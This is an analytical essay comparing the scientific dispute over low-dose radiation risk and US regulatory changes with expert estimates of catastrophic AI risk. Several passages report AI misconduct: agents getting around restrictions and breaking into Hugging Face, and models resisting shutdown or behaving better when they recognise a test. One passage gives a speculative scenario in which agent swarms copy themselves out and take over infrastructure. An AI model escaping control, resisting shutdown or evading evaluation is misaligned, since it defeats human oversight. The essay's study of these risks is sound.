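The linear and quadratic curves agree at 1 Sv. At 10 mSv, a hundredth of that dose, the linear risk falls to a hundredth of its value and the quadratic risk to a ten-thousandth, so the two differ a hundredfold. If a million people each received 10 mSv, the linear curve would predict 500 extra deaths, the linear-quadratic 250, the quadratic 5 and the threshold curve none. The hormetic curve would predict about 120 fewer deaths than without the exposure.

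Many specialists compromise by keeping the straight line but dividing its slope at low doses by a number called the dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor (DDREF). For the linear-quadratic curve in the table, the DDREF is 2, because that curve's risk per sievert at very low doses is half that of the linear curve.

### Why the data cannot easily decide

Researchers would need a large group of people to settle the matter by counting cancers among those who received 10 mSv. The number needed can be estimated from a case in which N people each receive a dose D, and the researchers know exactly how common cancer deaths would have been without it.

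With a 20% baseline, they expect 0.2N cancer deaths. Chance makes the actual number vary, with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 × N), or 0.4√N. On the linear curve, radiation adds 0.05DN deaths. In a one-sided 5% test, researchers accept an excess as real only if it is more than 1.645 standard deviations, which chance alone would produce one time in twenty. To have an 80% chance of passing the test when the linear curve is true, they need a true excess another 0.84 standard deviations higher, so about 2.5 altogether:

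0.05DN = 2.5 × 0.4√N, which gives N = 400/D².

To detect any extra cancer deaths from radiation, researchers need to study about 400 people exposed to 1 Sv, 40,000 exposed to 100 mSv, or 4 million exposed to 10 mSv. At 1 mSv they would need 400 million, more than the population of the United States. Among the 4 million people exposed to 10 mSv, about 800,000 would die of cancer anyway. The researchers would be looking for another 2,000 deaths, while chance alone shifts the total by about 800.

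A smaller study will usually detect no extra deaths, even if the linear no-threshold (LNT) model is correct. For 100,000 people exposed to 10 mSv, LNT predicts 50 extra deaths, and the study would have about a one in ten chance of detecting them. A negative result would therefore be almost no evidence that the dose is safe or that LNT is wrong.

In practice, researchers do not know the baseline exactly. If they estimate it from an unexposed group of the same size, they need twice as many people in each group. Bias is a bigger problem, because a larger sample doesn't reduce it. Say smoking adds 15 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. If the share of smokers is a third of a percentage point higher in the exposed group than in the comparison group, that difference alone produces the whole 0.05% increase the researchers are looking for.

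The ICRP gives the same explanation for why population studies stop being informative at low doses. In a passage that US regulators quote, it wrote that cancer risk among atomic bomb survivors is proportional to dose down to about 100 mGy. Below that, chance variation and small biases "increasingly tend to obscure evidence concerning any radiation-related risk".

### How different bodies read the evidence

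In 2005 and 2006, two expert groups went over this ground and came to opposite conclusions.

The American committee, the seventh on the Biological Effects of Ionizing Radiation (BEIR VII), wrote the National Research Council's *Health Risks from Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (2006). It concluded that biological and biophysical data support the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, and that even a tiny dose may slightly raise a person's chance of cancer. It estimated that if 100 people each received 100 mSv, about one would develop cancer from the radiation and about 42 would develop cancer from other causes.

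A year earlier, the French Academy of Sciences and National Academy of Medicine had published *Dose-effect relationships and estimation of the carcinogenic effects of low doses*, by Aurengo, Averbeck and colleagues (2005). They pointed out that good population data cover doses from 200 to 5,000 mSv, while a medical X-ray examination delivers 0.1 to 20 mSv. They doubted that LNT was valid for estimating cancer risk below 100 mSv, and doubted it even more below 10 mSv. They argued that cells respond differently to slight damage, repairing it or destroying themselves, so extending a straight line down from high doses ignores a change in the biology. They also cited animal experiments, about 40% of which had found fewer cancers than usual after low doses.

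The National Research Council's BEIR VII committee knew about such experiments and gave some of them less weight. In certain animals, tumours appear only after radiation has killed many cells, which low doses do not do, so the curves look as if they have a threshold. The committee set these results aside as a poor guide and found the remaining animal data "not inconsistent with" a linear curve without a threshold. That is a modest claim, since the same data can be consistent with several curves. The French academies' argument had a similar weakness. They showed that cells have defences against low doses, but a threshold exists only if those defences work every time, and even effective defences can sometimes fail.

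The ICRP takes a position between the two. It has described the support for LNT from population studies as "considerable, although not decisive", and it divides the risk by 2 at low doses, where BEIR VII divided by 1.5. In an annex published in 2021, UNSCEAR reviewed the biology again and found good justification for inferring risk with a no-threshold model, because mutations play a well-established part in cancer. It also listed ways radiation might act that could change this conclusion.

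Three bodies support some version of LNT and one opposes it, but the three are not independent. According to the National Research Council's biographies of the BEIR VII committee, at least five of its 17 members had served on or advised the ICRP or UNSCEAR. Roger Cox, who directed Britain's National Radiological Protection Board, had worked with both. Some overlap is unavoidable because few people know this subject well, and it doesn't make the conclusion wrong. But a government that counts three endorsements is counting some people's judgment more than once. The same applies to AI, where Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and leads the separate international safety report.

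Each of these reports gives a clear answer, so someone who read only one would underestimate the disagreement. Much of the dispute over radiation has been between panels, although an earlier BEIR committee split publicly. The UN AI panel has no rival inside the UN system, so if its members disagree as much as these bodies did, governments would have to learn of it from the panel's own report.

### Nuclear workers and children's CT scans

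Studies published since then have made a high threshold harder to defend. The most important is the International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS). Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers in France, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, followed 309,932 workers whose employers had monitored their doses. About a third had died by the end of the study, 28,089 of them from solid cancers. The researchers compared workers with higher and lower accumulated doses who were alike in age, sex, country and other respects, so they did not need a baseline from the general population.

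They found that the death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. On that estimate, the rate is about 5% higher for a worker with a cumulative dose of 100 mGy than for a worker with no dose. A crude calculation from a 20% baseline risk gives an increase of about 10 percentage points per gray, twice the risk on the linear curve in the table.

The average worker in the study had received only about 20 mGy. By the formula above, detecting a linear effect in a group that all received 20 mSv would take about a million people. INWORKS needed fewer because its workers' doses varied. The formula squares the dose, so one worker at 100 mSv provides as much statistical information as a hundred workers at 10 mSv. The more heavily exposed minority therefore supplied much of the information, and the overall result is weaker evidence about 10 mSv than the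 size of the study suggests.

The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only doses below 100 mGy. The estimated risk per gray roughly doubled, and its confidence interval widened. None of the curves in the table is steeper at low doses than at high ones, so if the doubling is real, LNT underestimates the danger. The doubling could also be due to chance or errors in the dose records. The study had no individual smoking histories, so the researchers also tried leaving out lung cancer, which smoking would distort most, and the result changed only modestly.

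These workers received their doses over years, while the atomic bomb survivors received theirs in an instant. Many scientists had expected slow exposure to be considerably less harmful, which is one reason for the DDREF. The worker data give little support for a large correction.

Children are more sensitive to radiation than adults, and many of them have CT scans. Bosch de Basea Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of hematological malignancies from CT radiation exposure in children, adolescents and young adults*, followed 948,174 Europeans who had been scanned before the age of 22. Their risk of blood cancer nearly tripled per 100 mGy to the bone marrow. Because these cancers are rare in the young, this amounts to one or two extra cases per 10,000 children in the twelve years after a typical modern scan. Some of the children could have been scanned because of a cancer that had not yet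 been diagnosed, in which case the scan didn't cause it. Researchers can reduce this problem by leaving out the first years after a scan, but they can't be sure of removing it.

Data on the atomic bomb survivors do not settle how cancer risk rises with dose. *Solid Cancer Incidence among the Life Span Study of Atomic Bomb Survivors* (Grant et al., 2017) found that a straight line fit the data for women well, while for men the risk curved upwards with dose, as in a linear-quadratic model. Nobody has a good biological explanation for the difference.

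A threshold at 100 mSv was a respectable hypothesis in 2005 but now looks unlikely. The French academies' doubts about doses below 10 mSv remain unresolved, mainly because no feasible study could settle them.

### A scientific claim and a cautious rule

People who defend LNT may be defending a scientific claim, that risk is proportional to dose even at the lowest doses, or a rule for protecting people, that regulators should act as if it were. The rule can be sensible even if the claim is doubtful.

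At 10 mSv, the linear curve gives a risk of 0.05% and the threshold curve gives zero. A regulator who thinks the two curves are equally likely would get an average risk of 0.025%, or 250 expected deaths in a million people. This uncertainty halves the linear estimate but does not justify treating the dose as harmless. Giving weight to hormesis would lower the estimate, but an even split between the linear and hormetic curves above still gives an average of about 190 deaths.

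The bodies disagree less about using LNT to set safety rules than about using it to estimate the risk from low doses. The French academies accepted LNT as a practical tool for setting rules above 10 mSv, but objected to using it to estimate the risk of an X-ray. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and most civilian uses of radioactive material, adopted LNT in 1991 "as a policy matter" and said at the time that scientists had not firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer.

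But the rule is cautious only if reducing radiation does no harm. A doctor who avoids a 10 mSv scan to spare the patient a calculated risk of 1 in 2,000 may miss a burst appendix. In 1977 the ICRP warned against relying on a deliberately cautious estimate to choose between alternatives, because the real risk might be lower and the alternative might be worse. A panel that reports a cautious figure should therefore tell governments how large a safety margin it includes. Otherwise they may add their own margin, or compare the figure with an estimate of another danger that includes none.

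### The American argument over LNT

The argument became national policy in May 2025, when President Trump's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) called for a wholesale revision of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules to speed up reactor construction. The order said that models with no safe threshold lack a "sound scientific basis" and produce "irrational results", such as requiring nuclear plants to protect people from radiation below natural levels. It directed the commission to reconsider LNT and to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses below which no further precautions would be needed.

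The order gave no scientific source for its verdict. BEIR VII and INWORKS are a scientific basis, whether or not one finds them convincing, though nobody has demonstrated harm from doses as low as the natural background. The comparison with natural radiation is also weaker than it seems, because natural radiation may be harmful too. On the linear curve, 3 mSv a year for seventy years would cause about one cancer death per hundred people. More radiation would add to that risk, and the question would be whether avoiding the extra radiation is worth the money.

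The order also targeted ALARA, the principle that a company must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are under the legal limit. ALARA follows from LNT, under which a dose below the limit still carries some risk. The Department of Energy dropped ALARA from its own rules first, without public rulemaking, as Zhang (2026) reported in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the department adopted no direct replacement.

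The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its proposal, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, in July 2026. The proposal kept the linear model as the most appropriate one available and did not make the scientific finding the president had announced. The commission wrote that "no consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative" exists. It considered determinate limits for cancer but rejected them because no scientific consensus supports a threshold. It cited a 2020 review of low-dose studies which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem (10 mSv). A worker exposed to the legal limit of 5 rem a year would be well above such a threshold.

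This was consistent with the commission's past behaviour. In 2015 it received three petitions to abandon LNT, partly on the grounds that low doses are good for people, an idea known as hormesis. It turned them down in 2021, finding no compelling evidence for hormesis and no authoritative advisory body that recommended basing regulation on it.

The commission proposed removing ALARA. It argued that companies were treating "reasonably achievable" as "possible", and spending far more than a dose reduction was worth for fear of being penalised. The proposal would replace ALARA with requirements that depend on dose. Workers who may receive more than 0.1 rem a year would need training, and employers would have to individually monitor those who may receive more than 0.5 rem. The 5 rem limit for workers would stay, but companies could apply for higher public limits in particular cases. A report from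 Idaho National Laboratory had recommended going further and raising the dose limits for workers and the public, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*.

Some of the commission's reasoning is hard to follow. It wrote that it would use "selected aspects" of the linear model without emphasizing the absence of a threshold, and called it overly simplistic to conclude that even the lowest dose increases risk. But a straight line through zero gives some risk at every dose above zero. The commission could have argued instead, as parts of the proposal do, that these risks exist but are too small to be worth reducing. A regulator is entitled to make that judgment about money and safety, and it would not require disputing the science.

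The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the change, telling reporters, "We're just removing the ambiguity", as McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. Zhang quotes a scientist from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which sees no technical or practical basis for the change and suspects that companies will profit from it. In *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, Pappas (2026) wrote that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now. This could happen because companies would not have to keep reducing doses that were already below the limit, but the commission expects most existing plants to operate much as they do now.

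Senator Patty Murray asked for a public comment period longer than 45 days, and Nieh (2026) refused. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 17 February 2027 as the planned date for the final rule, almost three months after the president's deadline.

### Attributing harm and inferring risk

UNSCEAR's 2012 report removes much of the confusion about low doses by separating attribution from inference. Attribution means determining whether radiation caused harm that people have already suffered, while inference means using a model to estimate how much harm an exposure may cause.

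A doctor can identify the cause of a radiation burn, because the injury is distinctive and the doctor can usually rule out other causes. Nobody can do this for one person's cancer, which looks the same whatever caused it. Epidemiologists can attribute an increase in cancer across a population to radiation, but only if the increase is too large to be due to chance, as it was with thyroid cancer after Chernobyl. The committee concluded that nobody can reliably attribute increases in disease to long-term exposure at around the level of natural background radiation.

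Researchers can infer a risk for any dose, however small, but the estimate is only as reliable as the model. The committee therefore advised against multiplying very small doses by very large populations to estimate the number of victims.

The committee approved this text a year before its Fukushima meeting. Its statement at that meeting about "discernible" cancers was about attributing cancers to radiation. The committee could have made this clear by giving the inferred risk alongside the statement.

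The UN AI panel has to report both attributions and inferences. It can attribute the break-in at Hugging Face to AI agents, because investigators can examine what the agents did. Any probability of human extinction is an inference. The panel wrote that no reliable estimate was available, but it could still have reported which assumptions lead people to high or low estimates.

### Fifty calculated deaths

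UNSCEAR advised against estimating deaths by multiplying very small doses by large numbers of people. For example, if a factory released a radioactive gas that spread around the world and gave 100 million people 10 µSv each, a little more than an American gets from nature in a day, the collective dose (the dose per person times the number of people) would be 1,000 person-sieverts. At a risk of 5% per sievert, the estimate would be 50 deaths.

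About 20 million of those people will die of cancer anyway, and that total varies by chance by about 4,000 either way. Researchers would need 4 trillion people to detect the effect of 10 µSv. The same release causes 25 deaths on the linear-quadratic curve and essentially none on the quadratic and threshold curves, and it prevents about 12 on the hormetic curve.

The figure of 50 deaths is therefore an average that holds if risk stays proportional to dose down to 10 µSv. A newspaper that reported "factory kills 50" would be treating an inference as an attribution, and so would the factory's owners if they announced that it had killed nobody. The number could also be higher than 50, because INWORKS does not rule out a steeper curve at low doses.

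The ICRP also advises against predicting deaths this way, and there is a reasonable case for that advice. Multiplying a tiny risk by a huge population gives a number that people may mistake for a count of actual deaths, and they may then demand expensive protection against a risk that might not exist. Vanmarcke made the same complaint.

Ignoring the sum also has problems. If the linear curve is right, 50 people die, just as they would if 1,000 people had each received 1 Sv, but because the dose is spread thinly, nobody can identify which deaths it caused. Each person's risk is tiny, at 1 in 2 million. But a thousand such factories would give everyone 10 mSv and cause 50,000 deaths by the same calculation, and a regulator who assessed them one at a time and dismissed each risk as trivial would approve them all. Someone who gives the linear curve a one in ten chance of being right, and thinks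 the risk is otherwise zero, should still expect five deaths from the first factory.

UNSCEAR accepted that health authorities may need such projections to compare options and allocate money, provided that they use the method consistently, take full account of the uncertainties and treat the deaths as notional. The committee's 1958 report had used the same type of calculation to estimate how many cases of leukaemia continued nuclear testing might cause worldwide. A panel could follow this advice by printing the estimate of 50 deaths in the same row as the results from the other curves and the individual risk of 1 in 2 million. Readers would then find it difficult to quote the total without seeing what it depends on.

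Regulators who distrust collective dose still use it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposes, as an example of a reasonable cost, that a company need not spend more than $5,200 to avoid one person-rem (0.01 person-sievert). At a risk of 5% per sievert, one person-rem corresponds to 0.0005 deaths, so the figure comes to about $10 million per calculated death. If radiation were harmless below some threshold, avoiding doses under it would save nobody, and the figure would make no sense there.

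The commission expects the new rule to save companies and regulators about $10.5 million a year in total. At the commission's own value of $5,200 per person-rem, that equals about 2,000 person-rem, or one calculated death, a year. If removing ALARA let the collective dose across the United States rise by more than that each year, the rule would by this measure cost more than it saved.

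## What estimates of extreme AI risk rest on

Most estimates of extreme AI risk are probabilities that people gave when asked. The others come from multiplying such probabilities together, or from reasoning about incidents and laboratory tests. Nobody has measured anything for extreme AI risk comparable to the high-dose data point that all the curves in the radiation dispute pass through.

### Forecasting panels

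The most detailed recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It started in 2025 with more than 300 AI experts, 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting political and economic events. In May and June 2026 the organisers asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills over 10% of the world's population (today, more than 800 million people) within five years.

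The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In 2030, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers if progress is slow, but can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks if progress is rapid.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Risk by 2030 | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
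| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The scenarios make these answers more useful than a single number. A government that thinks slow and rapid progress are equally likely could average the two answers and get a risk of about 6% by 2100. It could then adjust this estimate as it learned how fast AI was improving, without asking the experts again. The estimate is rough, because it ignores everything between the two scenarios and because averaging medians is not exact.

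The forecasters also wrote down their reasons. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach 10% of the population, because some expected smaller disasters to make governments step in first. Most expect smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

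The main weakness of the catastrophe forecasts is that nobody can check them in time to use them. The same institute had already faced this problem in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. This works only if the best way to predict others' answers is to work out the truth.

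Few participants changed their minds. AI experts' median final estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, under the same 10% definition, was 12%, and superforecasters' was about 2%. For extinction, meaning fewer than 5,000 people left alive, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers, and they show that both the superforecasters and the AI experts underestimated how fast AI would improve. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and the AI experts 24.6%. The superforecasters' larger error weakens the usual reason for preferring their low risk estimates, although someone can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right about how dangerous it is.

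In 2024 the institute published a follow-up, an adversarial collaboration in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk tried to find out why. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. "Existential catastrophe" covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. Both sides looked for events before 2030 that might bring their estimates closer, but they expected one of the best candidates to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

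The organisers also asked about a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including large falls in population and very low well-being. The worried group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. The 170-fold disagreement about this century was therefore largely about how soon AI would do severe harm and how complete the harm would be. A panel that reported only the figures of 20% and 0.12% would give the impression that the sceptics thought AI was safe.

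### Surveys of researchers

Surveys reach more people than forecasting panels do, but each respondent gives the questions less thought. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About half answered a question on the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. Depending on the version of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome this bad.

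Only 15% of the researchers invited took part, so critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to do so. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (2025) that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

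That is a good answer to the charge of bias, but if people who can't remember thinking about a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may not draw on much evidence. Publishing at an AI conference shows that someone can build or analyse AI systems, which is a different skill from judging how governments and companies will handle much more capable ones. The figures are also three years old. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 the results were still "coming soon".

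A newer study produced much higher estimates because it asked about much smaller catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm. Assuming no new safety measures, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

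"Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The dollar threshold is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the threshold for deaths, at the roughly $10 million per calculated death that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses for radiation. An expert who expected a very expensive cyberattack could therefore have given the same answer as one who expected a million people to die.

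Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the thresholds might not be equivalent. They also warn against adding the 18 figures together, because the catastrophes may share causes. They suggest their looser definition helps explain why tournament forecasts for 2030 are much lower, at 0.01% to 0.35%. Another reason for caution is that experts rated only the risks in their own field, and people may choose to study a risk because they think it is serious.

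An estimate can depend more on who is asked than on anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean, and its median was roughly ten times theirs. The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk. Their question also had an added reference to "unimpeded" AI development, and they answered it after more than two further years of AI progress.

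*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Models learn from human writing, including these surveys and the arguments about them, and many learn from similar text, so a panel that counted them as 241 more experts would be counting many of the same opinions again.

### How the question changes the answer

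*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys. The AI Impacts survey contains a clear example, because its organisers randomly gave respondents one of three versions of the extinction question.

| What the question asked about | Median answer |
|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
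| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the third probability can't be higher than the first. Yet the median answer to the third question was twice the median answer to the first. No individual contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version. But the versions were assigned at random, so it's unlikely that the third group was simply more pessimistic. More plausibly, naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. A panel investigating loss of control would naturally ask the third question, and would probably get a higher number as a result.

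The answer scale can have a far larger effect. Grace describes an experiment from the 2022 tournament's research in which the organisers gave some members of the public examples of unlikely events, such as dying from lightning (a 1-in-300,000 chance), and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. A shift of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

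The organisers changed the examples and the scale at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the effect. Grace doubts that the experiment undermines the survey of researchers, because as far as Grace knows nobody else has observed the effect, and because someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% would be more likely to type 0% or 1% than 5%. The second argument is a reasonable reply to the idea that people mistype tiny numbers, but perhaps many respondents have no settled belief and produce one to suit the scale. Specialists have usually thought about the question before, so their answers should be less affected. A panel could check whether the scale affects its own members by asking each of them twice, once on each scale.

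Errors can also occur when survey answers are reported. In 2025, LEAP's organisers asked experts to predict what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%. The first report wrongly presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected the wording after readers complained. An expert who expected half the panel to say progress had been rapid would answer 50%, however likely they thought rapid progress was.

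Individuals also give different numbers for different questions. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two figures from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks: a 10% chance that AI will "wipe out humanity in the next 20 years", and more than 50% for "the existential threat", with no time limit in the quotation. Both estimates could be sincere, but a journalist could quote only the higher or the lower one.

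### Multiplying conditional probabilities

Some analysts split the catastrophe into steps rather than asking for one overall number. For example, they might estimate the chance that someone builds a sufficiently capable AI and then, assuming each earlier step has happened, the chances that it has harmful goals, that it escapes human control, and that nobody can repair the damage. They multiply the four to get the overall risk.

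Breaking an estimate into steps lets readers see which step they disagree with, but the result is very sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. Four steps at 50% each multiply to about 6%, while four at 80% give 41% and four at 20% give 0.16%. An analyst who is a little too confident about every step ends up far too confident about the total. Splitting an event into more steps also tends to lower the result, unless the analyst raises the probability of each step to compensate.

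In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates used a model of this type and got a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Bates put more weight on the shape of the distribution than on that figure, arguing that "means are misleading" when the inputs are this uncertain.

Suppose, for example, that each of the four steps is equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%, and that the steps are independent. There are 16 equally likely combinations. In 11 of them the overall risk is below 1%, in four it is about 7%, and in one it is 66%. The average is 6.25%, and about two-thirds of that comes from the single worst combination. The risk is probably below 1%, but a government that planned only for that case would ignore the less likely combinations that account for most of the average risk.

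Independence is also a strong assumption. If AI is hard to understand, it will probably be harder both to give it the right goals and to keep it under control. In an extreme case, where there is an even chance that all four steps are 90% likely or that all four are 10% likely, the average risk rises from about 6% to 33%, even though each step still averages 50%. A panel given such a model would need to know how its designer handled these connections.

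### Reasoning from incidents and tests

The UN AI panel based its September brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. One great advantage of such evidence over surveys is that it describes actual events.

It is harder to argue from the Hugging Face incident to a catastrophe. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes a possible "Hugging Face-incident-on-steroids", in which a swarm of AI agents takes control of the company that built it and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. The real incident is good evidence that agents will sometimes get around restrictions and break into another company's systems. It is weaker evidence that they could keep control of a company whose staff were trying to stop them, and almost no evidence that they could defeat a government. Those later steps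 depend on abilities that the agents in the incident did not demonstrate.

Counting the harm AI has caused so far doesn't help estimate the risk either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. A trend drawn from those deaths would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe current AI, and people are worried about future systems.

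In laboratory tests, researchers can put a model in situations that have not yet arisen outside the laboratory. If some models resist being shut down in a test, the behaviour is possible. But researchers design many of these tests to provoke bad behaviour, so its rate in tests is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. Tests can also understate the rate, as the UN panel noted in July, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Incidents and tests are therefore better at showing that a step in a catastrophe is possible than at estimating the probability of the whole sequence.

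### The range of views in November 2026

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects individual estimates of the chance of "doom" from AI, which run from below 0.01%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It acknowledges that people mean different things by "doom", so the estimates are not all for the same outcome. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give no percentage but expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's.

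The most prominent recent warning came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano opened his lectures in Toronto by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

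A week later, Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk for the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers press ahead without precautions. This is consistent with the earlier statement, because a 50% risk over three years is equivalent to a constant risk of about 21% a year, which is significantly more than 10%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, but the headline omits this and the higher figure for development at full speed.

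These numbers are far higher than LEAP's, but Christiano was estimating the chance of takeover and LEAP's experts were estimating the chance of mass death. Christiano thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die in a takeover. If, for illustration, half of all takeovers killed more than a tenth of humanity, his 50% estimate would imply a 25% chance of that happening within three years. LEAP's median expert gave 1% by 2030, even with rapid progress. With the definitions matched this way, Christiano's figure is still about 25 times as high, so the two sides disagree about more than definitions.

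Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published a very different view, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, in the same week as the lectures. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the transformation will be slow because people and organisations will change slowly. They want a wide range of defences against AI risks, and consider society's resilience the most neglected. They give no probability of catastrophe.

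Part of the disagreement is about what recent progress shows. Constantin reports that Christiano changed his view partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI has advanced rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, such as proofs, but they see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. If AI can't do that kind of research, it can't rapidly build its own successors, and Christiano's shortest timelines become much less likely.

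Evidence can narrow this dispute. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models, and if reviewers start accepting the papers, one of the main reasons for expecting slower progress will no longer hold. Their point about slow institutions is a weaker reply to Christiano, because his scenario can begin inside a data centre, with AI systems that improve AI systems, and doesn't depend on hospitals or law firms adopting AI. Slow institutions might even make things worse, since they would also be slow to respond.

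### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on such probabilities. They reason that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, so it can't legitimately rely on a forecaster's estimate unless the forecaster can justify it. They then go through the ways a forecaster could justify an estimate and argue that each fails for AI.

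The usual way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of a crash from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Human extinction from AI has no such class. People have suggested the industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species, but neither can be used to estimate how likely humans are to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

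A forecaster with no past cases to go on may still have a tested theory. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can use physics to calculate how large an impact would have to be to cause one. No such theory exists for AI, because the outcome depends on inventions nobody has made yet and on how governments respond to them.

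The remaining basis for these estimates is trust in the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary events is almost no evidence of accuracy on rare ones. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that they report 1% for anything less likely, and so overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold.

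The two forecasters differ on only about 1% of events, and only slightly on those. Under the logarithmic score, a standard scoring rule for forecasts, their average scores differ by around 0.01², or 0.0001. The effect of luck on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so telling the two apart would take around 1/0.01⁴, or 100 million, forecasts. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion. Radiation researchers have a similar statistical problem when they look for a few extra cancers among many.

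The essay adds reasons to think the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will be enormously powerful are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate. New forecasters may also start from the published medians, so agreement could grow without any new evidence.

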